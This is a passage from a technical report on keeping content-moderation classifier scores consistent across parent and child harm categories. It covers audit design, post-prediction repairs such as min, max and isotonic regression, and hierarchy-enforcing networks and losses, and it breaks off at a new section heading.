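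Accuracy on the narrow categories doesn't prevent contradictions here either. BioCLIP 2, a model specialised in biology, chose the right plant species for 95% of images but contradicted 60% of those answers at a higher level of the taxonomy. *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* (Li, Zheng and Ling, 2026) describes the same failure in vision-language models. In that paper, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason through the hierarchy beat the 72-billion-parameter version without that training by over 10% on average, in both leaf accuracy and consistency.

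None of these rates can be used as an estimate for safety classifiers. The set-up most resembles a guardrail that asks a language model a separate question about each harm category, but the subject matter is still quite different. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL are also well behind today's best models, which may contradict themselves less.

### Designing an adequate audit

An audit should first settle which pairs nest. In OpenAI's taxonomy, the hate, harassment, sexual and violence pairs clearly do, and the illicit and self-harm pairs belong in a separate table. The auditor should then check the definitions against labelled data. Giunchiglia and colleagues kept only the rules that every label in their dataset satisfied, so they dropped even the rule that an object can't move both towards and away from the camera car, because a few labels were wrong. A safety auditor would do better to read the exceptions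 before discarding a pair, since a pair can be sound despite a few labelling mistakes.

The inputs should include a large random sample of real traffic, because only this gives the violation rate that an operator faces. The sample can be very large, since counting violations requires no human labels and OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free. Rare child categories require especially large samples. Suppose the auditor wants 400 texts flagged as threatening hate, and the classifier flags about as many texts as belong to the category. If the category makes up 0.03% of traffic, the auditor needs about 1.3 million texts. The active learning used by Markov and colleagues raised the proportion to 0.67%, which would reduce the number needed to about 60,000. But this method over-represents some texts, so the auditor must record each text's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly.

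Four hundred child flags are enough for a useful estimate. If 5% of them lack a parent flag, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3% to 7%. With only 100 flags, it would be about 1% to 9%. If an auditor finds no violations among n flags, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, so finding none among 300 flags rules out only rates above about 1%.

The mean margin needs a confidence interval too, but the usual formula works poorly because most margins are zero and a few are large. A bootstrap is safer. The auditor repeatedly draws a new sample of the same size from the original inputs, with replacement, and records how much the mean margin varies. Each draw should take whole inputs, because the pairs within one input are not independent, and should keep variants of one text together so that twenty edits of the "kittens" text don't count as twenty separate pieces of evidence. Reporting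 the share of inputs with margins above 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 would also help separate trivial violations from serious ones.

The audit needs to report results separately for each language, with enough child flags in each. The developer who tested "I kill your with axe" also tried a Finnish version, which scored 0.007 for violence instead of 0.996. No category came near a plausible threshold in Finnish, so a decision violation was practically impossible. A low violation rate in a language may simply mean that the classifier detects very little in it, so the audit should also report the share of harmful texts it catches in each language, which does require human labels.

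Results for images should also be reported separately. Of the four clear pairs in OpenAI's taxonomy, only violence and violence/graphic has two categories that both apply to images. The auditor should exclude the other pairs for inputs without text, because their scores can make the violation rate too high or too low. In the response posted in *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, every text-only category scored exactly 0 for an image, which would add several trivially coherent pairs to the denominator. In the war-film example, the scores from these pairs would instead add a false violation.

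Finally, the auditor should record the thresholds, the service's own flags and the exact model version. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its endpoint, so a rate reported only for "omni-moderation-latest" could soon apply to a model that is no longer in use.

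## Correcting incoherent scores after prediction

An operator who can't retrain a classifier can still make its scores coherent by adjusting them before anyone uses them. The repairs in this section need only the scores for one input and a list of which categories fall within others. This information isn't enough to determine which of two contradictory scores is wrong, so each repair relies on a different assumption about which one is, and the choice of repair affects how much harm the operator misses.

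### Lowering the child, raising the parent, multiplying

The "kittens" text from the previous section scored 0.912 for sexual and 0.938 for sexual/minors. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz give two simple repairs for such a pair:

min repair: child's new score = min(parent's score, child's score)

max repair: parent's new score = max(parent's score, child's score)

Min makes both scores 0.912 and max makes both 0.938. Neither changes a pair that is already coherent.

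In a larger hierarchy, min works from the top down. It compares each category's score with its parent's corrected score and keeps the lower one. In *Prediction of Human Phenotype Ontology terms by means of hierarchical ensemble methods*, Notaro, Schubach and colleagues (2017) extend this to categories with several parents by using the lowest of the parents' corrected scores. Their algorithm orders categories by the longest path from the top, so it corrects all of a category's parents before the category itself. They prove that the result is always coherent, and the running time grows linearly with the size of the hierarchy.

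Max sets each category's score to the highest among the category and all its descendants. The operation is still commonly used. *GHiML* (2026), a method for labelling seabed images, applies it during training instead of correcting scores afterward.

The product repair relies on the fact that a child's probability is its parent's probability multiplied by a conditional one:

P(child | x) = P(parent | x) × P(child | parent, x).

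Developers can compute a child label's score by multiplying the parent's score by the probability of the child given the parent. That probability can't exceed 1, so the child's score can't exceed the parent's. In a tree, they multiply these probabilities down the path from the top. *Hierarchical Ensemble Methods for Protein Function Prediction* (Valentini, 2014) reviews several methods that use such conditional probabilities. To estimate them, developers train the child's classifier only on examples that belong to the parent, for instance teaching it to pick out threats among hateful texts.

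Most safety classifiers don't provide conditional scores. If a threatening-hate score already estimates P(child | x), multiplying it by the hate score counts the uncertainty about hate twice. Suppose a classifier correctly estimates the probability of hate as 0.5 and of threatening hate as 0.4. Multiplying them would lower the threatening-hate score to 0.2, even though the original scores were already coherent.

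### Moving to the nearest coherent scores

Min assumes that the parent's score is right, and max assumes that the child's is. Isotonic regression is a compromise that changes the scores as little as possible overall. If the original scores are s₁, s₂ and so on, it finds the coherent scores g₁, g₂ and so on that minimise

(g₁ − s₁)² + (g₂ − s₂)² + …

For a single pair that violates the constraint, both scores become their average, which is 0.925 for the "kittens" text. An operator who trusts one score more can use a weighted average. Giving the parent three times the child's weight would make both scores about 0.919. The result approaches the min repair as the parent's weight increases and the max repair as the child's weight increases.

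For a tree, the algorithm merges categories into blocks that share one score:

1. Start at the bottom, with each category as its own block.
2. Move up to the next category and compare its score with the blocks directly below it.
3. If any of those blocks scores higher, merge the category with the highest one. Give the merged block the average of all the original scores in it, and treat any blocks that were below the absorbed block as now below the merged one.
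4. Repeat step 3 until no block below scores higher, then continue up the tree.

Suppose hate scores 0.40 and has two children, threatening hate at 0.70 and an invented category at 0.50. The correction first averages hate with threatening hate, so both become 0.55. The other child is now below its parent, so it keeps its score of 0.50. Averaging all three scores would also be coherent, but the sum of squared changes would be larger (0.047 instead of 0.045).

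This algorithm requires each category to have only one parent. For other hierarchies, *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques* (2025) describes an exact method that repeatedly splits the problem into an upper and a lower part and solves each separately. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. In *Online Evidence-Containment Prediction over Text Spans under Distinct Queries*, Liu and Ding (2026) applied exact isotonic regression to families of up to 3,885 nested text passages, with a median time of 0.36 milliseconds.

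### Why the nearest coherent scores are more accurate

When a classifier's scores violate the hierarchy constraint, isotonic regression replaces them with the nearest coherent scores. This lowers the squared error for any true labels that obey the hierarchy, where squared error is the sum of the squared differences between the scores and the labels, coded as 1 or 0. Min and max don't have this guarantee.

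To prove this, let s be the list of original scores, g the nearest coherent scores and v the true labels, all treated as vectors. Any weighted average of two coherent vectors is also coherent, because if the child is no higher than the parent in both, the same holds for the average. Since g and v are both coherent, so is g + t(v − g) for any t between 0 and 1. No coherent vector is nearer to s than g is, so

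|g + t(v − g) − s|² ≥ |g − s|².

Expanding the left side, cancelling |g − s|² and dividing by t gives

2(g − s)·(v − g) + t|v − g|² ≥ 0.

As t shrinks towards 0, the second term vanishes, so (g − s)·(v − g) ≥ 0. The original squared error is therefore

|v − s|² = |v − g|² + |g − s|² + 2(g − s)·(v − g) ≥ |v − g|² + |g − s|².

After the repair, the squared error is |v − g|². This is lower than the original squared error by at least |g − s|², which is positive whenever the original scores were incoherent.

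For a single pair with violation margin m, each score moves by m/2. The error falls by m²/2 if the labels are both true or both false, and by m + m²/2 if only the parent is true. With the rounded scores for the "kittens" text, m is 0.026, so the error falls by about 0.0003 in the first case and 0.026 in the second. The table compares this with the other repairs, treating the product repair as if the child's score were conditional. Negative numbers in the table are improvements.

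| Repair | New scores (parent, child) | Change in error if both labels are true | If only the parent is true | If neither is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min | 0.912, 0.912 | +0.0039 | −0.0481 | −0.0481 |
| Max | 0.938, 0.938 | −0.0039 | −0.0039 | +0.0481 |
| Product | 0.912, 0.855 | +0.0170 | −0.1480 | −0.1480 |
| Isotonic | 0.925, 0.925 | −0.0003 | −0.0263 | −0.0003 |

Isotonic regression is the only repair that improves the scores in every case, but it never improves them the most. Taking the minimum or the product makes the scores worse if the text really is sexual content involving minors, and taking the maximum makes them worse if the text is innocent.

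Predd, Osherson and colleagues prove a much more general result in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007). A scoring rule penalizes each probability once the truth is known, and it is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty only by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. For any continuous proper rule, every incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent replacement with a lower total penalty in every possible outcome, while no coherent set can be replaced by a different set that does at least as well in every outcome. This argument for coherence rests only on accuracy, unlike the better-known argument that incoherent beliefs lead people to accept bets they are sure to lose.

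Squared error is a proper rule, and so is log loss, which developers commonly use to train classifiers. The "nearest" coherent scores depend on the rule. For log loss, the proof by Predd and colleagues leads to averaging the log-odds of the two scores, which would make both "kittens" scores 0.926 instead of 0.925. The theorem also allows a different rule for each category, so it covers weighted averages if the errors have the same weights. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) shows that similar results hold even when the total penalty isn't a simple sum over events.

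The guarantee above doesn't apply to absolute error, which isn't a proper scoring rule. Someone who believes an event has a probability of 0.6 can lower their expected absolute error from 0.48 to 0.47 by reporting 0.65. Punera and Ghosh (2008), in *Enhanced Hierarchical Classification via Isotonic Smoothing*, nevertheless minimised the absolute change in scores because it is less sensitive to noise. For a single pair with equal weights, min, max and the average are equally good by this criterion, since any shared score from 0.912 to 0.938 gives the same total change.

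### What the guarantee leaves out

The gain from correcting scores can be too small to matter. When Liu and Ding predicted which passages contained the answer to a question, isotonic regression reduced the mean squared error only from 0.0087 to 0.0085. A method that also learned from passages it had already checked reached 0.0031. The hierarchy seems to help much more once some labels are known, because if a passage contains the answer, so does every larger passage around it. Similarly, a reviewer who confirms that a text is threatening hate has also confirmed that it is hate.

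Punera and Ghosh found no real benefit from isotonic repair alone when they classified newsgroup posts into a hierarchy of topics. With one type of classifier, accuracy went from 0.74 to 0.734. It rose to 0.86 only when they also required each parent's score to equal that of its highest-scoring child. That requirement suited the newsgroup data because every post belonged to one of the narrowest topics. Plenty of hateful text, however, isn't threatening. If a classifier correctly scored an insult high for hate and low for threatening hate, the requirement would force the two scores to be equal.

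The most encouraging results come from biology. In *Consistent probabilistic outputs for protein function prediction*, Obozinski, Lanckriet and colleagues (2008) predicted which of 2,931 functions each of 2,000 proteins had. About 11% of the parent-child pairs were incoherent, with more than two violations per protein having a margin above 0.5. The team tested 11 repairs and scored each method by the number of other methods it significantly beat minus the number that beat it. Isotonic regression outscored the unrepaired predictions in all but 4 of 360 comparisons.

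These gains may not carry over to harm categories, because the protein hierarchy is much deeper. In one of the paper's examples, confident and correct scores for four intermediate functions outweighed low scores for two broader ones. A pair such as hate and threatening hate has only two scores, so if one is wrong, there is only one other score to weigh against it.

Many of the other repairs that Obozinski and colleagues tested made the predictions less precise. They suggest this is because a repair combines the confidence of many separate predictions, and estimating confidence well is harder than judging whether a prediction is roughly right. This is a reason to calibrate each category's scores before repairing them, although the repair may undo the calibration. In the earlier example of 1,000 inputs, averaging the child's correct 0.8 with the parent's 0.5 would give both categories 0.65,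 which is too low for each.

Lower squared error doesn't guarantee a better ranking. Suppose a threatening text scores 0.5 for hate and 0.8 for threatening hate, and an ordinary insult scores 0.9 and 0.7. The threatening text correctly ranks higher for threatening hate. Isotonic regression changes both of its scores to 0.65 and leaves the insult's scores alone, so the insult now ranks higher. A reviewer working down the list would then reach the threat later, even though the squared error has fallen.

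Decisions can get worse for the same reason. "I want to kill them" scored 0.227 for hate and 0.413 for threatening hate, which average 0.320. If the threshold for both categories were 0.4, the text would be flagged for threatening hate before the repair and for neither category after it. In general, when only the child's score reaches a shared threshold, averaging flags both categories if that score is at least as far above the threshold as the parent's is below it, and otherwise flags neither. This is a reasonable tie-break, but it ignores how harmful a missed threat would be.

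Finally, the guarantee fails if the categories don't really nest, as may be the case for self-harm and self-harm/intent. Suppose a message belongs only to the intent category, and a classifier gives it 0.2 for self-harm and 0.9 for intent. The squared error is only 0.05. Isotonic regression would change both scores to 0.55 and raise the error to 0.505. An operator should repair only pairs whose definitions clearly nest.

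### Missed harm and false alarms

When parents and children share a threshold, min only removes a child's flag if its parent is not flagged, and max only adds a flag to a parent if any of its descendants was already flagged.

In the earlier example, 60 of the 300 detected threats had no hate flag. Min would remove those 60 correct alarms, while max would send them to a team that reviews only hate flags. If all 60 had been harmless, min would have removed 60 false alarms, and max would have sent them to the team.

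The operator can decide by comparing the costs. Let r be the share of these texts that are harmful, M the cost of missing a harmful text and F the cost of reviewing a harmless one. Flagging them is worthwhile if

r × M > (1 − r) × F.

If a miss is nine times as bad as an unnecessary review, max is better when more than 10% of the texts are harmful (here, more than 6 of the 60). So max is usually the better choice when a flag only sends a text to a human reviewer.

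Min makes more sense when a flag in the child category triggers a drastic automatic action, such as closing an account for sexual content involving minors. Requiring the parent category to be flagged too protects some innocent users but also misses some offenders, so the operator should still send the texts that lose their flags to a reviewer.

The number of subcategories matters too, because max lets any one of them raise the parent's score. Opir's 16 top-level labels have an average of 61 narrower labels beneath them. If each of the 61 independently gave a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless texts, max would produce a false alarm at the parent on about 6% of them. This may partly explain why max was one of the weaker repairs when Obozinski and colleagues ranked proteins within each function. Valentini notes that when methods pass children's predictions upwards, one poor child classifier can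 similarly spread its errors to every ancestor. One remedy in that review is to weight each child by its accuracy on separate validation data. Min has the opposite weakness, since one wrongly low score near the top of a hierarchy suppresses every category beneath it.

Notaro and colleagues propose a compromise, one version of which averages each parent's score with those of any children that outscore it, then applies min. For a single parent and child, this gives the same result as isotonic regression. They prove that it catches at least as many true cases as min alone, but it may also raise more false alarms.

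Labelling a sample of violations can show which repair suits a given pair of categories. In the example of 1,000 inputs, max would correctly raise the parent's score from 0.5 to 0.8 on every incoherent input. If the heads' abilities were swapped, max would raise the parent's already correct score from 0.2 to 0.4, while min would lower the child's score from 0.4 to 0.2, closer to its true value of 0.

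Without such labels, isotonic regression is the safest choice for anyone who uses the scores as probabilities, for example to estimate how much hateful content is on a site. Operators should also keep the original scores, because the corrected ones no longer show which texts got incoherent scores from the two heads.

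## Networks and losses that enforce the hierarchy

A developer who can train the classifier has more options than an operator who can only correct its scores. Some methods impose a hard constraint, which prevents the network from scoring a child above its parent, while others impose a soft constraint, which penalizes violations during training but can't rule them out afterwards. Researchers have tested these methods mainly on gene functions, images and puzzles, so we mostly have to infer how well they would work on harm categories.

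### The max layer and its loss

The best-known hard constraint is C-HMCNN, the network that Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz introduced in 2020. Its lower part is an ordinary network with one output per category. On top sits a layer that applies the max repair. If the lower network outputs a for the child and b for the parent, then

child's score = a

parent's score = max(a, b).

Unlike a repair after prediction, the layer is present during training, so the lower network can adapt to it.

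The layer causes problems if the developer keeps the usual loss, cross-entropy, which is −ln(score) for a true label and −ln(1 − score) for a false one. To minimise the loss, training computes its gradient for each output, which measures how the loss would change if that output rose slightly. Training then moves the output in the opposite direction, so a negative gradient raises the output.

Suppose a text is hateful but not threatening, and the lower network outputs 0.3 for threatening hate and 0.1 for hate. The layer raises the hate score to 0.3. Both scores now depend only on the child's output, and the loss is

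−ln(1 − a) − ln(a), with a = 0.3.

The gradient is 1/0.7 − 1/0.3 = −1.9 for the child's output and 0 for the parent's. Training would therefore raise the threatening-hate output, although the text contains no threat, and leave the hate output unchanged.

C-HMCNN avoids this by changing one term. When the parent label is true, the loss takes the maximum only over categories that really apply to the text:

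parent's loss = −ln(max(b, a × y)),

where y is 1 if the child label is true and 0 if it is false. In the example y is 0, so the total loss becomes −ln(1 − a) − ln(b).

| Loss | Gradient for the child's output | Gradient for the parent's output | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy after the max layer | −1.9 | 0 | raises the child, leaves the parent |
| C-HMCNN's loss | 1.4 | −10 | lowers the child, raises the parent |

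When the parent label is false, the loss still uses the maximum over the outputs for the parent and all its descendants. Every descendant is also false, so lowering the highest output is always right. *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2021) proves that this loss never pushes any category's output in the wrong direction.

Ordinary cross-entropy works worse in deep hierarchies, because each true ancestor that takes its score from a false child pushes that child's score up. With n such ancestors, training correctly lowers the child's score only if it is already above n/(n + 1), which is 0.5 for one ancestor and 0.91 for ten. In a harm taxonomy with an "unsafe" label above hate, threatening hate would have two ancestors, and the threshold would be 0.67.

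### How much the layer and the loss each contribute

Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz first compared the two losses on an artificial task with nine rectangles in a square, where one category contained all the others. Over ten runs, the network with the max layer had an average AUPRC of 0.938 with ordinary cross-entropy and 0.974 with C-HMCNN's own loss. The best run reached 0.990 with either loss, but the worst was 0.871 with cross-entropy and 0.964 with C-HMCNN's loss, so cross-entropy mainly made training unreliable.

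On real data, the layer seems to matter more than the loss. The same paper compared three versions of a network on eight gene-function datasets. Average AUPRC was 0.225 with the min repair applied after training, 0.237 with the max layer and cross-entropy, and 0.241 with the max layer and the new loss. About three quarters of the improvement came from training with the layer.

The main comparison covered 20 datasets: 16 on gene functions, two on medical images, one on microalgae and one on emails. C-HMCNN had the highest AUPRC on 17, and HMCN-F, an earlier network with a soft constraint, had the highest on the other three. C-HMCNN's margins on gene functions were usually below 0.01, so the count of wins makes its advantage look bigger than it was. On the emails, the only text dataset, C-HMCNN scored 0.756 and HMCN-F scored 0.724.

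The layer adds no parameters, works when a category has several parents, and needs only a table of which categories contain which. For OpenAI's 13 categories, this table has 169 entries.

The lower network also no longer has to learn the whole parent category. In another artificial test, the child category was one rectangle and the parent category was that rectangle plus a second one. When the two rectangles were far apart, the network relied on the child's output throughout the child's rectangle, where it exceeded the parent's raw output on 100% of points. That figure fell to 85% when the rectangles partly overlapped and to 0% when the child's rectangle lay inside the other. A hate output trained this way might learn mainly slurs and stereotypes, with threats covered by the threatening-hate output.

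This affects how to interpret the scores from before the layer. A child output above the parent's shows that at least one head is wrong in a classifier with separate heads, but it may be normal in C-HMCNN. For the same reason, removing the layer after training would leave a hate score that misses many threats.

### Rules with "not"

The 2021 paper extends the method to a network called CCN, which accepts rules of the form "if these categories apply and those don't, then this one applies". In the paper's example, an image that shows the abdomen, but not its middle or upper part, must show the lower abdomen. A harm taxonomy might have a rule that unsafe text in none of the listed categories belongs to "other harm".

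CCN scores the "if" part of a rule as the lowest score among its conditions, using 1 − score for each "not". It then raises the conclusion's score to that value if it is lower. Suppose "unsafe" scores 0.8 and the only listed category scores 0.4. The "if" part scores min(0.8, 0.6) = 0.6, so "other harm" must score at least 0.6.

The loss needs the same kind of correction as before. In one of the paper's examples, a false conclusion gets its score of 0.6 from a true condition. Ordinary cross-entropy would lower the true condition's output, while CCN's loss raises it. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz report that CCN outperformed standard multi-label methods on 16 datasets, even though those methods also had the rules applied to their outputs after training.

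Rules with "not", however, are guaranteed to hold only at a threshold that the developer fixes in advance, normally 0.5. If an operator raised the threshold to 0.7 in the example above, the classifier would break the rule by flagging the text as unsafe (0.8) without flagging either the listed category (0.4) or "other harm" (0.6). Plain parent-child rules hold at any threshold, as long as all categories share it. CCN's rules can also only add labels, so developers can't use them to make two categories mutually exclusive.

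### Penalties for violations

The soft methods leave the network's outputs alone and add a term to the loss. HMCN, which Wehrmann, Cerri and Barros introduced in 2018, adds a squared penalty for each parent-child pair:

λ × max(0, c − p)²

Here c is the child's score, p is the parent's, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Of HMCN's two versions, HMCN-F gains parameters with every level of the hierarchy, while HMCN-R is smaller but slightly less accurate.

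This penalty is weak where labels are available. For the earlier text, with a child at 0.3 and a parent at 0.1, its gradients are 0.4λ for the child and −0.4λ for the parent. Ordinary cross-entropy on separate outputs, with no max layer, already gives 1.4 and −10. The penalty's gradients also shrink as the gap between the two scores narrows, so training can leave small violations in place. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz accordingly class HMCN as a network whose outputs still need repair afterwards.

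Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, derived a penalty that works for any logical rule. Treat each score as the chance that an independent coin flip makes that label true. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the resulting labels satisfy the rule. For a parent and child, the only forbidden result is a true child with a false parent, which has probability c(1 − p). The loss is therefore

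−ln(1 − c(1 − p)).

If the parent scores 0.4 and the child 0.7, this is −ln(1 − 0.42) = 0.545. The table compares it with the squared penalty at λ = 1.

| Parent's score | Child's score | Coherent? | Squared penalty | Semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.7 | no | 0.09 | 0.545 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | no | 0.04 | 0.315 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | yes | 0 | 0.288 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | yes | 0 | 0.010 |

The third row shows that the semantic loss can penalize correct scores. If a text has a 50% chance of being threatening hate and is otherwise harmless, both scores should be 0.5, yet the loss is nearly as high as for the violation in the second row. The formula treats the two labels as independent, so it includes a 25% chance of a threat without hate, which can't happen. With a large weight, the semantic loss could push correct scores towards 0 or 1 and make the classifier less well calibrated.

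The main advantage of the semantic loss is that it needs no labels, so a developer can also apply it to unlabelled text. When Xu and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from 100 labelled images, adding the semantic loss on unlabelled images raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. When all the images were labelled, the loss made practically no difference. The loss enforced the rule that every image shows exactly one digit. A parent-child rule narrows down the answer much less, so the benefit for harm categories would probably be smaller.

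The semantic loss takes very little compute for a single pair of labels. With a complicated set of rules, summing over every permitted combination of labels can be very slow, so the developer needs a more compact way to represent those combinations.

### Removing impossible combinations

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, turned the same idea into a hard constraint. Their layer computes a probability for each whole combination of labels, y, given the input x:

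P(y | x) = q(y | x) × k(x, y) / Z(x)

The network supplies q, its unconstrained probability for the combination. The factor k is 1 if the combination satisfies the rules and 0 if it doesn't. Z is the total probability of all permitted combinations, and dividing by it makes the results sum to 1. In the simplest version, where q treats the labels as independent, a parent at 0.4 and a child at 0.7 give these figures:

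| Combination | Before the layer | After the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Parent and child | 0.28 | 0.483 |
| Parent only | 0.12 | 0.207 |
| Child only | 0.42 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.18 | 0.310 |

The parent's new score is 0.483 + 0.207 = 0.690 and the child's is 0.483. Here Z is 0.58, and the semantic loss is −ln(0.58) = 0.545, so in this case the loss measures how much probability the layer would have to discard. Unlike the independent version, the full layer can also learn that some labels tend to occur together.

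Ahmed and colleagues' experiments show that hard and soft constraints can differ widely in the share of predictions that satisfy the rules.

| Task | No constraint | Semantic loss | Semantic probabilistic layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path in a small grid | 7.0% | 75.2% | 100% |
| Predicting a person's ranking of sushi | 2.7% | 69.8% | 100% |
| Cheapest path across a game map | 56.9% | 61.2% | 100% |

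These rules are far stricter than those of a hierarchy, because one wrong step breaks a path. A soft penalty would therefore leave fewer violations among harm categories, but the results in the table are no reason to expect zero.

The team also compared the layer with C-HMCNN on 12 hierarchical datasets. Both methods' predictions were always coherent. The layer predicted the complete label set correctly more often on 11 datasets and about equally often on the other. It got the complete set right for 58.7% of the microalgae images, against 48.2% for C-HMCNN, but for only 8.2% of the emails, against 6.0%. C-HMCNN got slightly more individual labels right on most datasets, so an operator who acts on each flag separately may see no benefit from the more elaborate layer.

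The layer can represent any hierarchy, as well as exclusions and other logical rules. The computation it needs depends on the rules, because the developer must first compile them into a circuit, a network of sums and products that covers the permitted combinations without listing each one. The circuit for the game map had a size of about 10 billion. Harm taxonomies are much smaller. OpenAI's four clearly nested pairs allow 81 coherent combinations out of 256, few enough for a program to list. Researchers still use both the semantic loss and the layer. *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies* (2026) compiles formal descriptions of category relationships into circuits and uses them for both methods.

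For larger sets of rules, *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) replaces the circuit with a sequence of small corrections. It takes the variables in an order the user chooses. For each variable, it works out which values the earlier decisions still allow, then shifts the probabilities just enough to make an allowed value the most likely. On game maps of 30 by 30 squares, CASPER always produced valid paths, while the exact methods ran out of time and the approximate ones produced valid paths less than 7% of the time.

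CASPER guarantees coherent decisions but not coherent scores. In the earlier example, the parent scores 0.4 and the child 0.7. If CASPER handles the parent first, it decides "no" and leaves the parent's score at 0.4. It must then decide "no" for the child, so it lowers the child's score to just under 0.5. The decisions agree, but the child still outscores the parent, and an operator who used a threshold of 0.45 would flag only the child. Handling the child first would give "yes" for both, with the parent just above 0.5 and the child still at 0.7. The order therefore determines whether CASPER lowers the child's score or raises the parent's, as the choice between the min and max repairs does.

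### Adding up the narrowest categories

A developer can also get a hard constraint from a standard component. A softmax converts a network's outputs into probabilities that sum to 1 across options that exclude each other. If the options are the narrowest categories, or leaves, the developer can calculate each broader category by addition:

P(parent) = the sum of P(leaf) over all leaves inside the parent.

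No child can score higher than its parent, because the parent's score is a sum that includes the child's. For hate, the leaves could be "threatening hate", "other hate" and "no hate". If they score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, hate scores 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. Without the "other hate" leaf, every hateful text would count as threatening.

A single softmax over an entire harm taxonomy would be a mistake, because a text can be both hateful and sexual. A separate softmax for each parent and its children avoids this and needs only three outputs for a parent with one child. Self-harm would need five outputs if both its subcategories are nested under it, because a text can express intent and give instructions at once.

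Where siblings do exclude each other, summing is stricter than the max layer. If two exclusive children score 0.4 each, the parent's probability must be at least 0.8, but the max layer would allow 0.4.

Another hard method works from the top down. It trains the network to estimate the parent's probability and the conditional probability that the product repair needs. In *Hierarchical classification at multiple operating points*, Valmadre (2022) found that settling the broad question first gave worse results. He trained image classifiers on 10,000 species in a seven-level hierarchy, with 50 images per species. He measured average precision, calculated to reward predictions for being specific as well as correct.

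| Method | Average precision | Hard constraint? |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax over species, summed upward | 66.9 | yes |
| Top-down, siblings exclude each other | 60.7 | yes |
| Top-down, siblings scored separately | 60.6 | yes |
| Separate output for every category | 58.8 | no |

The summed softmax did better at almost every balance between specific and safe answers, although it was trained without the hierarchy. Valmadre thinks this is because broad categories are very diverse, so a network learns them better from detailed labels. To test this, he trained classifiers at different levels of the hierarchy. At one broad level, accuracy was 82.7% for a classifier trained on that level's labels and 87.3% for one trained on species labels.

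If this carries over, training on separate labels for threats, slurs and stereotypes could improve the overall hate score even if nobody uses the narrower scores. The effect would probably be smaller, since most harm categories have only one or two subcategories. Top-down methods scored slightly higher than the summed softmax on species missing from the training data (51.6 and 51.1 against 49.5). New forms of abuse appear all the time, so this exception could matter for moderation.

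### Boxes inside boxes

Box embeddings represent each category and each input as a box in a high-dimensional space. A category's score is the share of the input's box that lies inside the category's box. If the threatening-hate box is entirely inside the hate box, any part of the input's box that lies inside the first also lies inside the second, so the child category can't score higher than its parent on any input.

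In one dimension, a box is an interval. Let hate run from 0.2 to 0.8 and threatening hate from 0.3 to 0.5. An input from 0.4 to 0.9 then scores 0.8 for hate and 0.2 for threatening hate. Suppose instead that training has left threatening hate running from 0.3 to 0.85, so that it extends past the end of hate. An input from 0.75 to 0.95 would then score 0.25 for hate and 0.5 for threatening hate. Inputs that don't overlap the part outside hate would still get coherent scores.

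Training usually only encourages containment. *Box Embeddings* (2021), which presents a software library for the method, uses the loss

−ln(volume of the overlap between parent and child / volume of the child).

This is 0 when the child's box is entirely inside the parent's and grows as more of the child's box sticks out. For the faulty boxes above, it is −ln(0.5/0.55) = 0.095. The constraint is soft during training, but a developer can check afterwards whether the boxes nest by comparing their edges. If the boxes nest exactly, the guarantee covers every possible input, which testing on sample texts could not establish.

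Boxes can represent categories with several parents, and they can overlap without nesting, as hate and sexual content do. *Modeling Fine-Grained Entity Types with Box Embeddings* (2021) found that boxes can learn a hierarchy from labelled data without being given one. A survey, *Geometric Relational Embeddings* (2023), notes that methods that don't represent categories as regions can't preserve the logical structure. A longer work of the same name, *Geometric Relational Embeddings* (2024), adds exclusion rules and reports few violations, though not zero, on 12 tasks. *Graph Neural Network based Hierarchy-Aware Embeddings of Knowledge Graphs* (2026), which predicts traits of yeast, still takes the soft approach, rewarding the network for placing each subclass's box inside its superclass's.

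### Current practice

The max layer is still the usual choice when labels can overlap. *GHiML* (November 2026) calls C-HMCNN the predominant framework for such problems and puts it at the end of every model it compares on seabed images. This makes the comparison fair to the models, but it doesn't test whether another constraint would do better. For a dataset where each image shows exactly one species, *GHiML* uses a softmax over 10,000 endpoints and sums the probabilities up the hierarchy.

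*GHiML* also sets a separate threshold for each category, chosen to maximise F1, but a parent's threshold is never higher than any of its descendants' thresholds. Together with the max layer, this rules out decision violations. Rare categories are still hard to detect. On a hierarchy of 293 categories of seabed life, the best model's F1, averaged over categories, was only 17.8%.

| Method | Hard or soft | Main cost | What it can represent |
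|---|---|---|---|
| C-HMCNN | hard | a modified loss | any hierarchy, including several parents |
| CCN | hard, but only at a preset threshold for rules with "not" | a modified loss | hierarchies and rules that add labels |
| HMCN's penalty | soft | a weight to tune; more parameters per level in HMCN-F | any hierarchy |
| Semantic loss | soft | a weight to tune; slow for complex rules | any logical rule |
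| Semantic probabilistic layer | hard | grows with the size of the circuit | any logical rule |
| CASPER | hard for decisions, not for scores | compiling the rules; choosing an order | any logical rule |
| Summed softmax | hard | an output for every leaf | trees whose leaves exclude each other |
| Top-down probabilities | hard | lower accuracy in Valmadre's tests | trees, with exclusive or overlapping siblings |
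| Box embeddings | soft, unless the boxes nest exactly | replacing the output layer | hierarchies with several parents, and overlaps |

For a taxonomy the size of OpenAI's, the amount of computation hardly matters. A softmax for each parent and its children seems best for a developer who wants scores to behave as probabilities, while C-HMCNN is easier to add to an existing network. Like the repairs, both methods suit only categories that really nest.

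### Sharing decisions with human reviewers

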